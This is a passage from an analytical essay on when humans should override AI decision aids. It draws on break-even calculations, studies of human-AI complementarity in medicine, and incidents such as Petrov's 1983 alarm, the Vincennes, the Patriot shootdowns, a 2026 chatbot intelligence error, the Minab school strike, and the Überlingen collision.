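If the hospital sided with the consultants when only they saw cancer, it would find 66 cancers and raise 17 false alarms. Siding with them when only the AI saw cancer would avoid 79 false alarms but miss 157 cancers. The junior residents were right in only a third of their disagreements with the AI, but acting on every cancer that they alone reported would still add 97 cancers, along with 58 false alarms. These trade-offs would look worse in routine screening, where cancer is much rarer and more of the alarms would be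 false. At least a tenth of the readings in this study involved cancer.

### Errors that both sides make

A person who makes the same mistakes as the AI never catches them. In the table, the AI's accuracy stays at 90 percent and the manager's at 80 percent, and only the share of cases both get wrong changes.

| Out of 100 decisions | Never wrong together | Independent errors | Manager shares all the aid's errors |
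|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 72 | 80 |
| Only the aid right | 20 | 18 | 10 |
| Only the manager right | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Disagreements | 30 | 26 | 10 |
| Best accuracy the pair could reach | 100% | 98% | 90% |

In the last column, the manager and the aid agree 90 percent of the time, but the manager can't correct any of the aid's errors, and every override makes the outcome worse. The rate of disagreement alone doesn't show whether a pair is accurate or makes the same mistakes, so someone has to check the outcomes of cases on which they agreed as well as those on which they differed.

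People and AI sometimes make the same error without the AI influencing anyone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an AI that suggested diagnoses during practice consultations, but hid its suggestions from some of the doctors. The AI was wrong in 47 of the hidden cases, and the doctors made the same error in 19 of them (40 percent). When doctors could see a wrong suggestion, they made the same error in 29 of 51 cases (57 percent), though the difference could be due to chance. Automation bias can't explain the 40 percent, because those doctors never saw the AI's suggestions.

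*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar overlap in ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. Cases the AI got wrong also tended to be hard for people. The paper's averages imply that people working alone were right about 70 percent of the time. But when the AI was wrong and one person had rightly disagreed with it, a second person working alone was right only 47 percent of the time.

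Theoretical work supports this. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* models a person who, like the radiologists reading chest X-rays, treats the AI's answer as independent evidence. If less than half of the person's and the AI's information overlaps, even a weak AI improves the person's decisions. If more than half overlaps, the AI helps only if it is accurate enough, and the accuracy needed rises with the overlap. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) similarly finds that the more the person's and the AI's errors are correlated, the better the AI or the noisier the person must be for the AI's prediction to help.

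### What doctors catch that LLMs miss

The Boston comparison of o1 with two doctors did not show whether the doctors were right about the patients o1 got wrong. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, measured this kind of overlap in errors on a much larger scale. They took 2,133 written cases from an online platform for medical training, with 40,762 answers from physicians, and gave the same text to five LLMs, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Each LLM listed five possible diagnoses, while the physicians could list one or several.

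Depending on the model, the LLMs failed to list the correct diagnosis in 34 to 54 percent of cases. An individual physician listed it in 30 to 38 percent of those, so a physician could have supplied the diagnosis that the LLM missed in between 10 and 21 percent of all cases, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. Two LLMs also chose the same wrong diagnosis more often than an LLM and a physician did, so a physician may be a better check on an LLM than another LLM is.

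Zöller and colleagues then combined the lists with a formula. It gave a diagnosis a full point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third and so on, with more weight for sources that had been more accurate on other cases. One physician and one LLM combined in this way did better than either alone. But no physician saw an LLM's answer or had to decide whether to override it. The result shows the potential gain from combining their answers, and a doctor using an AI aid might achieve much less.

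The platform's editors chose cases partly for their teaching value, so the set may lack very rare cases and contain few simple ones. Zöller and colleagues therefore regard the improvement as an upper limit on what to expect in practice. All five models are also several generations old. Newer models probably miss fewer diagnoses, and those they still miss may be ones that physicians miss too.

### How often people pass the break-even point

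*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* includes counts from seven studies in which clinicians answered, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. Five used a simulated AI. The counts show how often clinicians kept their own answer when the AI disagreed. The ratio needed to beat the AI is the number of cases only the AI got right divided by the number only the clinicians got right, so it can be calculated from the counts without assuming independent errors.

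| Task | Kept own answer when it was right | Kept own answer when the AI was right | Ratio | Ratio needed | Beat both sides alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 91% | 84% | 1.08 | 1.27 | No |
| Heart tracings | 86% | 59% | 1.45 | 2.08 | No |
| Bleeding risk in bowel videos | 85% | 63% | 1.34 | 2.11 | No |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 85% | 66% | 1.29 | 1.35 | No |
| Ulcerative colitis | 78% | 66% | 1.17 | 0.82 | Yes |
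| Growths in the bowel | 64% | 23% | 2.74 | 0.72 | Yes |
| Spinal X-rays | 90% | 19% | 4.70 | 0.94 | Yes |

In all seven studies, the clinicians kept their own answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so their overrides were better than random. In the first four, this wasn't enough to make up for the AI's higher accuracy. In the last three, the needed ratio was below 1, which means the clinicians were more accurate than the AI. They met the test for those studies because most of the AI advice they accepted was right.

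In the four unsuccessful studies, the clinicians appear to have fallen short because they rejected so much correct advice from the AI. The paper attributes these failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. However, these clinicians kept their correct answers against a wrong AI 85 to 91 percent of the time, at least as often as in most of the successful studies.

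Berger and colleagues found the same problem in ten datasets, where people and AI disagreed in about a third of cases. Disagreements in which the AI was right made up 21 percent of all cases, and those in which the person was right made up 13 percent. To be more accurate than the AI, people therefore had to keep their answer over 1.6 times as often when they were right as when the AI was right. They kept it 80 percent of the time when they were right and 66 percent of the time when the AI was right, a ratio of only 1.2. By these averages, people with AI advice were about 4 percentage points more accurate than people alone but about 4 points less accurate than the AI.

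*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 ear, nose and throat doctors with an AI that correctly diagnosed 95 of 100 images. The doctors' unaided diagnoses differed from the AI's 499 times. When they saw its advice three months later, they accepted its diagnosis in 395 of those cases and rejected it in 104. Only about 32 percent of the rejections led to a correct diagnosis. The advice raised the doctors' average accuracy from 64 to 90 percent, but they would have reached 95 percent by always accepting it.

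The study's design probably made overriding look worse than it would be in a clinic. Yi and colleagues kept only images on which two specialists had independently agreed, which removed the ambiguous cases where a doctor's objection might have been most useful. The doctors also spent a median of three seconds on each image, although they had a minute.

### The average over hundreds of experiments

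Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g) so that results from different tasks could be compared. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people (g = −0.54), but it beat both when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46).

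In one of the experiments, people had the same kind of AI support for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone reached 81 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

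That may be true, but the break-even condition predicts a difference even if people are equally good at choosing in both tasks. Suppose they override the AI in 60 percent of the disagreements where they are right and 30 percent of those where the AI is right. If errors are independent, they would score 72 percent on the reviews, slightly below the AI, and 82 percent on the birds, slightly above people alone. To match the AI's accuracy, the first override rate must be 2.2 times the second for the reviews, but only 0.6 times for the birds.

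Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. In October 2026, the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a review in which AI agents find the studies and extract the results. It covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with generative AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, and the results varied widely, so the average is a poor guide to how well any particular aid will work.

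Some teams of people and AIs do better than the AIs alone. In the question-answering experiment *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), such teams got 81.7 percent of answers right, compared with about three-quarters for the best AI on the team. Only 7.7 percent of the final answers differed from both AIs' answers, so people probably made much of their contribution by choosing between two AIs, which is a different skill from overruling one.

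Most experiments also gave people little chance to learn when to override the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When the AI explained its advice and participants got this feedback, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (g = 0.30). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse (g = −0.31). No experiment varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. If feedback is what helps, a crisis manager may have little opportunity to learn, because the next flood may be years away.

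### A good record on ordinary evenings

Suppose the river rises dangerously on 10 evenings out of 1,000. An aid that always recommends staying at home is right on the other 990, when nobody needs advice, so it is 99 percent accurate. According to the break-even condition, the manager should hardly ever override it, even though it misses every flood.

A more realistic aid could have the same weakness. Suppose that on ordinary evenings the aid is right 99 percent of the time and the manager 80 percent, but that when an embankment has failed upstream the aid is right only 40 percent of the time and the manager 70 percent. On an ordinary evening, her ratio has to exceed 25. When an embankment has failed, it has to exceed only 0.29, and she would do better than the aid even if she overrode it in every disagreement. If such failures happen on one evening in a hundred, the aid's overall accuracy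 is still 98.4 percent, and if she relied on that figure she would trust the aid even when an embankment had failed.

Testing the aid on past emergencies helps only if there are enough of them. An aid that is right 74 percent of the time has about a one in twenty chance of being right in ten floods out of ten, so a perfect record over ten floods is weak evidence that it is right 90 percent of the time. The manager's accuracy in a rare crisis is just as hard to measure and may be lower than on ordinary evenings.

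Rare diseases provide some evidence, although without the time pressure of a crisis. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial AI on X-rays of children with brittle bone disease, which affects about 1 in 10,000 people. The developer had trained the AI on more than 600,000 X-rays, but not specifically on patients with fragile bones. Seven radiologists with an interest in children's medicine saw the same images without patient histories.

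The AI was right about 74.8 percent of the examinations and the average radiologist about 83.4 percent. In 86 cases, at least five of the seven radiologists disagreed with the AI, and they were right in 76 of them. If a hospital had adopted the AI because of its results on ordinary fractures and told its radiologists to defer to it, they would have read these children's examinations less accurately.

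The radiologists' accuracy still rose to 90.7 percent when they read the images again with the weaker AI's output. Part of the gain could have come from seeing the images a second time, though the readings were eight weeks apart. The AI's output mainly led them to drop false alarms, which fell from an average of 32 images to 14. But the number of individual fractures they missed rose from 41 to 47. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to leave a child's fracture untreated than to treat one that isn't there.

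### Systems that learn when to defer

The manager has to work out for herself when the aid is likely to be wrong. In learning to defer, an approach Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018, a system uses past cases to estimate in advance whether the AI or the person is more likely to be right about a new case, and gives the decision to that one. If the two kinds of error do unequal harm, the system compares the expected harm instead.

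Suppose a gauge fails on 5 evenings in 100. On the other 95, the aid is right 99 percent of the time and the manager 80 percent. When a gauge has failed, the aid is right 60 percent of the time and the manager 75 percent. The aid alone would be right on 97.1 percent of all evenings. If the manager decided only on the evenings with a failed gauge, that would rise to 97.8 percent, and she wouldn't need to recognise any of the aid's errors. The overall gain is small, and all of it comes from the evenings when the aid is weakest.

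A signal that works as well as the failed gauge is hard to find. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* used the AI's stated confidence, adjusted to match how often the AI had been right on a separate set of questions. When the adjusted confidence fell below a threshold, the researchers used a person's answer instead. GPT-5-mini alone was right on 68.9 percent of the questions and a majority vote of online participants on 49.9 percent. The best combination reached 69.3 percent, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

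People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9 percent of the questions, so a system that always chose the right side would have reached 77.8 percent accuracy. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions these were. On the tests of whether someone was being deceptive, its confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. The kind of question may be a better guide. In one set of conversations, people were good at noticing manipulation, while the AI was good at noticing technical threats. Experts might also have contributed more than the study's lay participants did.

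A deferral system for crises would need data from past crises in which both the AI and the person gave an answer and someone later established which was right. The river town may have one such case or none. It could run exercises instead, but the system would then learn only which does better in exercises. The system would also have to account for the time a person takes to decide. If the manager needs half an hour to study the file, and the road floods in two hours, her better judgement has to save more lives than are lost through the delay.

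## What happened in real incidents

Real emergencies in which a person and a machine judged the same danger are hard to study, and most of the known ones are military. Five are documented well enough to compare. The machines in the three older cases were conventional computer systems that followed rules written by engineers, not AI in today's sense, but their users had much the same problem as the river-town manager. The table uses the earlier scale of information equality, with "computer-filtered" in place of "AI-filtered" for the older systems.

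| Incident | System | What people had to go on | Did anyone contradict the machine before it was too late? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missile warning, 1983 | Satellites and rule-based software | Computer-filtered evidence, plus outside knowledge | Yes, correctly |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Radar and combat computers | Same file plus the scene | Yes, wrongly, and the crew did not realise it |
| Patriot shootdowns, 2003 | Rule-based air defence system | Computer-filtered evidence | No |
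| Chinese ship, 2026 | AI chatbot | AI-filtered evidence, for everyone except the analyst | Yes, with aircraft already in the air |
| Minab school, 2026 | AI-enabled targeting platform, role disputed | Not public | No, as far as is known |

### The Soviet missile alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow, monitoring the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, and no missiles arrived. The usual explanation is that the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

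Few documents support this account. The Soviet military investigated the alarm but did not publish a report. General Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the missile-defence forces and received Petrov's report, made the incident public in the 1990s. Two witnesses support the basic facts, but Petrov's reasons come only from interviews he began giving about 15 years later. The operations log can't confirm them because, by his own account, he left it blank during the alarm and was reprimanded for it.

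Petrov told David Hoffman of the Washington Post in 1999 that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." He also distrusted the system because it was new. He told the BBC in 2013 that a separate group of operators had registered no missiles, although the protocol required him to go by the computer. In terms of the missile-warning calculation, he had a low prior for an attack and thought a real one would rarely look like this. The four additional reported launches added little evidence of an attack because they came from the same system and could all have had the same cause.

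Petrov told the BBC that he phoned headquarters and reported a malfunction, although Keating repeats a common version of the story in which he decided not to alert his superiors. Petrov also said he had never been sure the alarm was false and put the odds at about even. If he remembered this correctly, his report was much more definite than his belief. An officer who heard only "malfunction" could not have known that Petrov thought an attack was as likely as not.

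It is also uncertain whether Petrov prevented a war. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither country would have considered using nuclear weapons on the evidence of a single system, and that ground radars and other sources would have had to confirm an attack. Russia had an interest in making its procedures look safe. But Petrov was also waiting for such a check, and told the BBC that he relaxed only when 23 minutes had passed without an explosion. The case is good evidence that a person can correctly reject a machine's warning, but much weaker evidence that accepting it would have ended the world.

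### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civilian and military aircraft. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter coming to attack them and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's investigation, which had the recorded data from the ship's Aegis combat system. His report found that the airliner had stayed in its assigned air corridor, transmitted a civilian identification code and climbed continuously from take-off. Crew members had told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, even though Aegis had the correct altitude throughout.

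The crew had the system's data and also knew what was happening around them, but this extra knowledge made their judgement worse. They were in a gun battle, and they knew that Iran had F-14s at Bandar Abbas. One sailor reported receiving a military identification code, which may have come from another aircraft on the ground because his equipment was probably still set to the airport's position. Fogarty concluded in his report that some of the crew then unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. He called this "scenario fulfillment". An officer did warn that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat.

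The main check was to warn the aircraft by radio, and it did not answer. The International Civil Aviation Organization later found that the airliner could not receive the warnings on the military frequency, and that its pilots probably did not realise the warnings on the civilian distress frequency were meant for them. An attacking fighter and an airliner were therefore both likely to stay silent, so the silence should hardly have changed the captain's estimate.

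The frigate USS Sides was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat, partly because his crew had detected none of the radar signals an attacking fighter would send. This is the closest any of the five incidents comes to a disagreement based on the same information, though it was between two people. The two ships had similar data on the aircraft, but the Sides was not in the gun battle.

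The system had the correct altitude data, but its displays made the aircraft's climb hard to see. An operator had to compare successive altitude readings on a small display, and nothing alerted the captain that the readings conflicted with his crew's reports. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed Fogarty's report and recommended improving the displays. The Navy also started a research programme on decision-making under stress. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims.

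### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the Vincennes case, the passengers would have survived if the crew had followed the machine's data. Fifteen years later, crews of the US Army's Patriot air defence system killed three allied airmen after accepting the system's output.

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as the battery's own. The battery's crew fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado. The UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary, published in 2004, found that the classification criteria were too broad. The Tornado had not answered the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United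 States, so its crew could not get a wider air picture from other units.

The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognising threats, not on spotting false alarms. According to the summary, if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have looked very dangerous to people who believed a missile was heading for them. They had no independent evidence against that belief, and the missing reply seemed to confirm it.

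On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, after the system reported a ballistic missile. According to *Army of None* (2018), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, the Army had by then ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby. When the supposed missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers readied but gave no order to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. People still had formal control over firing, but at least some of them did not understand that readying the launchers would cause the battery to fire.

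A 2005 report on Patriot's performance by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. That approach suited a war with heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

With those numbers, even a small error rate is dangerous. Suppose, hypothetically, that the system correctly recognised all nine missiles but also mistook one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. It would then raise 41 false alarms, and more than four out of five "missiles" on the screen would be friendly aircraft. This calculation shows why crews trained for a heavy missile attack had the wrong expectations for this war. The board recommended involving operators more, which would require changes to software, displays and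 training.

### The Chinese ship

During the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear weapons components. CNN reported the incident on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources. Schuler (2026) summarizes CNN's account in detail in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*.

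An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft had already taken off. The military called off the operation after officials reviewed the underlying intelligence and found the mistake.

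At the start, the analyst was best placed to disagree with the chatbot. If the analyst had read all the material the chatbot used, they both had the same evidence, but the chatbot may have found material the analyst hadn't read. Everyone who later received the report had AI-filtered evidence, because the report gave them the chatbot's conclusion instead of the underlying intelligence. They could ask whether a ship would plausibly carry such parts, but they couldn't see that the manifest pointed to something else.

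This is why the error could spread so far without anyone disputing it. If five officers read the report and didn't object, their agreement added almost no evidence that it was correct, because all five relied on the same reading of the manifest. A sixth officer who checked the manifest itself would add more evidence than the other five together.

The report probably made this worse because it had a familiar format and looked like an ordinary analysis. CNN also found that the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for checking AI-generated information, so an officer who receives a conventional-looking report may not know that it needs a different kind of check.

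Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may describe the analyst, who could have checked the chatbot's answer against the manifest. It describes the later readers less well, because the report did not give them the evidence that should have made them doubt its conclusion. Training them to be more sceptical of AI would help only if they knew that AI had produced the conclusion and could see what it was based on.

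CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times adds that CNN did not say where the ship was bound. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and there is no public inquiry comparable to the Vincennes investigation. It is also unclear what made officials look again, which matters because a routine check would mean the safeguards worked, though late, while one officer's chance curiosity would mean the military was lucky.

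### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Minab prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 dead, and *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press article published by Gulf News, says there is no final count. The US government has not directly accepted responsibility, but Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

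The best-supported explanation is old target data. Ali and Stewart (2026) had reported this possibility for Reuters by 11 March, in *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*. The same day, the New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. A Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the building as part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound, although a wall had separated the two for about a decade.

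In 2019, a US government intelligence analyst recorded in a digital tool that the site had changed, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The military has an optional procedure, target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anyone used it here, though one former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign.

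The evidence needed for a disagreement therefore existed, but it was not in the database. A commander and an AI that both relied on the database would have wrongly agreed that the building was military. On the scale of information equality, the people who approved the strike may have had filtered evidence, but the filter was a database that people maintained, and AI need not have been involved. What they saw is not public, so we can't place the case on the scale with confidence.

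### Did AI contribute to the Minab strike?

The US military was using the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled intelligence and command platform built by Palantir. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Maven's use that day does not show what it did with this target.

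Accounts of AI's role conflict. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Pentagon officials insist that Maven does not independently select or remove targets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Cooper as saying, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." Albergotti (2026), headlined *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes AI's part in the strike as unclear.

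The newest information suggests that AI played at least some role. According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported on 15 October that the Pentagon's unpublished investigation blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI. This account is secondhand, and "overreliance" could mean several things. Maven may have wrongly recommended the school as a target, and nobody questioned it. Or planners may have chosen the school from the old database, without a recommendation from Maven, and assumed the target was sound because the system hadn't flagged a problem.

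Humans and AI can both be to blame. People failed to update the database, but a faster system can turn old entries into strikes before anyone finds the mistake. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If an analyst needs two hours to check a target properly, checking them all would take 250 analysts working an eight-hour shift. But planners may have prepared many of the targets long before the war, when they had much more time. In that case, speed would be a poor excuse for not noticing that a building had been a school for years.

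Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely worked as programmed, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. But Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council also considered the failure to verify the target more than an ordinary mistake. In September it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, describes this as the United States intentionally targeting the school. That wording is easy to misread, because the mission found that US forces were reckless in aiming at the building without adequately checking what it was, which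 is different from knowing that it was full of children. The US government rejects the report.

The Pentagon's own findings could settle some of these questions. Crust News reports that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff the report would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. By early December, no release appeared to have been announced. There are also doubts about how thorough the inquiries have been. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a July CNN report that the military had delayed its intelligence review of the strike.

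### What changed in the targeting system

The Yeshiva World, citing Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has added more public information to the process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

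These changes give the AI the new task of flagging possible errors in the database. This might have saved the school, since the UN mission considered it clearly identifiable as one. The Decoder describes a proposal to compare targets automatically with services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. A current map is at least partly independent evidence, unlike a second reading of the old entry.

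The value of such warnings will depend on how many there are. Flagging 5 percent of the 13,000 targets struck in the first month would have given analysts about 22 a day to re-examine. Flagging half would have given them more than 200 a day, and they might have started dismissing the warnings as routine. Maven still can't correct the official database. If an analyst resolves a warning without updating the entry, the same mistake can return the next time someone plans a strike.

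### Why known cases are a biased sample

People learn about decisions like these mostly when something goes badly wrong or nearly does. The mid-air collision over Überlingen in 2002 led to a public investigation, as did the downing of the Iranian airliner. When an officer correctly dismisses a faulty alarm, the only record may be a line in a maintenance log. Cases where a crew accepts an accurate classification are even less visible, because nobody investigates them.

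The incidents that become public can suggest the opposite of what usually happens. Suppose officers override a warning system 1,000 times and are right 950 times. Of the 50 wrong overrides, 20 cause deaths and become public through inquiries, while only two of the correct ones become public. The public record then contains 22 overrides, 20 of them wrong, and makes officers who were right 95 percent of the time look reckless. If reporters instead favored stories of successful overrides, the same officers could look infallible.

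Secrecy makes the sample even less representative. Petrov's decision became known only because a retired general described it after the Soviet Union collapsed, and the incident with the Chinese ship only because four people talked to CNN. Analysts may have caught other false reports before any aircraft took off, and some false reports may never have been discovered.

A good outcome is also weak evidence of good judgement. Like the flood aid that always recommends staying at home, an officer who called every nuclear alarm false without looking at the screen would have been right every time so far. Petrov seems to have reasoned much better than that, but we can't infer this from his success alone. The evidence is his account of his reasons, which he gave years after he knew the alarm was false.

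Finding out whether overrides help would require counting the cases that drew no attention as well as the accidents. For Patriot, the Defense Science Board could compare the shootdowns with some 41,000 sorties, which is more than is known about most systems. But that figure doesn't show how often the computer misclassified a friendly aircraft and the crew held fire, or how often a crew hesitated over a real missile. Civil aviation comes closer to collecting this information. Since 1976, US pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report harmless mistakes and near misses to NASA in confidence. People choose what to report, so the records can't give reliable rates, but they include some errors that were caught in time.

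## How a disagreement is settled and who has the final word

### The collision over Überlingen

Late in the evening of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that detects nearby aircraft. When two aircraft with TCAS risk colliding, their systems coordinate, telling one crew to climb and the other to descend.

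About 43 seconds before the collision, a Swiss air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but the crew kept descending, and the controller, who didn't know about the TCAS instructions, again told them to descend. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

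TCAS had more current information than the controller. It checked the other aircraft's position about once a second, while his radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds. He was also covering two workstations alone. The Tupolev's crew received instructions from both and had no clear rule for choosing between them. Germany's accident investigators reported in 2004 that the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

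If both crews had followed TCAS, the Tupolev would have passed above the Boeing. If both had followed the controller, the Boeing would have stayed level and the Tupolev would probably have passed below it. Either rule could have prevented the collision, but the crews followed different ones. Two Japan Airlines planes had narrowly missed each other in January 2001 after one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller, and Japan had asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to clarify the rule.

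Since November 2003, ICAO rules have required pilots to follow a TCAS instruction immediately, even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once the crew reports the instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. TCAS has priority only on how to avoid the other aircraft, for less than a minute, and the pilots still fly the plane.

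### Five procedures

A town or a hospital that adopts a decision aid needs a rule of this kind before the first emergency. The table compares five.

| Procedure | What it needs | Time | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human always decides | A person with authority, access to the evidence and real freedom to refuse | As long as the person takes to judge the case | The person approves everything, or overrides correct advice too often |
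| The AI decides within a tested range | Many comparable past cases and a way to recognise an unfamiliar one | Seconds | The situation has left the tested range and nobody notices |
| Either side can block an irreversible act | A safe default if they disagree | Little more than the slower of the two | Doing nothing is also irreversible |
| A blind adjudicator decides | A third judge who is good at disputed cases | Minutes to days | The adjudicator has the same faulty file, or comes too late |
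| Both seek the fact that would separate their views | An observation that someone can make in time | As long as the observation takes | They disagree about values, or the fact is out of reach |

Humans can have the final word in name only. Keating cites a report by the Israeli magazine +972 that soldiers in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that marked people as suspected militants and was wrong up to 10 percent of the time. According to the report, an officer might spend about 20 seconds on a target. The Israeli military disputes this account. If it is accurate, people formally made every decision but corrected few of the system's errors.

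Giving a machine authority works best for a frequent, narrow task. US F-16 fighters have a system that takes the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, for example because the pilot has passed out. The pilot can cancel it, and it has saved at least ten pilots. The river town's council could likewise let the aid close a riverside car park whenever it forecasts a river level above four metres, because hundreds of past evenings show how accurate those forecasts are. The aid has no comparable record for evacuations. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar point about weapons in a dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes him as saying that today's frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons."

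### When either side can say no

Suppose the manager is right on 80 percent of evenings and the aid on 90 percent, whether or not a flood is coming, and their errors are independent. Who can block or trigger an evacuation then affects which errors the town makes.

| Rule | Floods missed | Harmless evenings with a needless evacuation |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the manager | 20% | 20% |
| Follow the aid | 10% | 10% |
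| Evacuate only if both recommend it | 28% | 2% |
| Evacuate if either recommends it | 2% | 28% |

If both must agree to evacuate, the town misses 28 percent of floods, because the two both recognise a flood only 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent of the time. If either can trigger the evacuation, the town misses only the 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 percent of floods that both fail to recognise.

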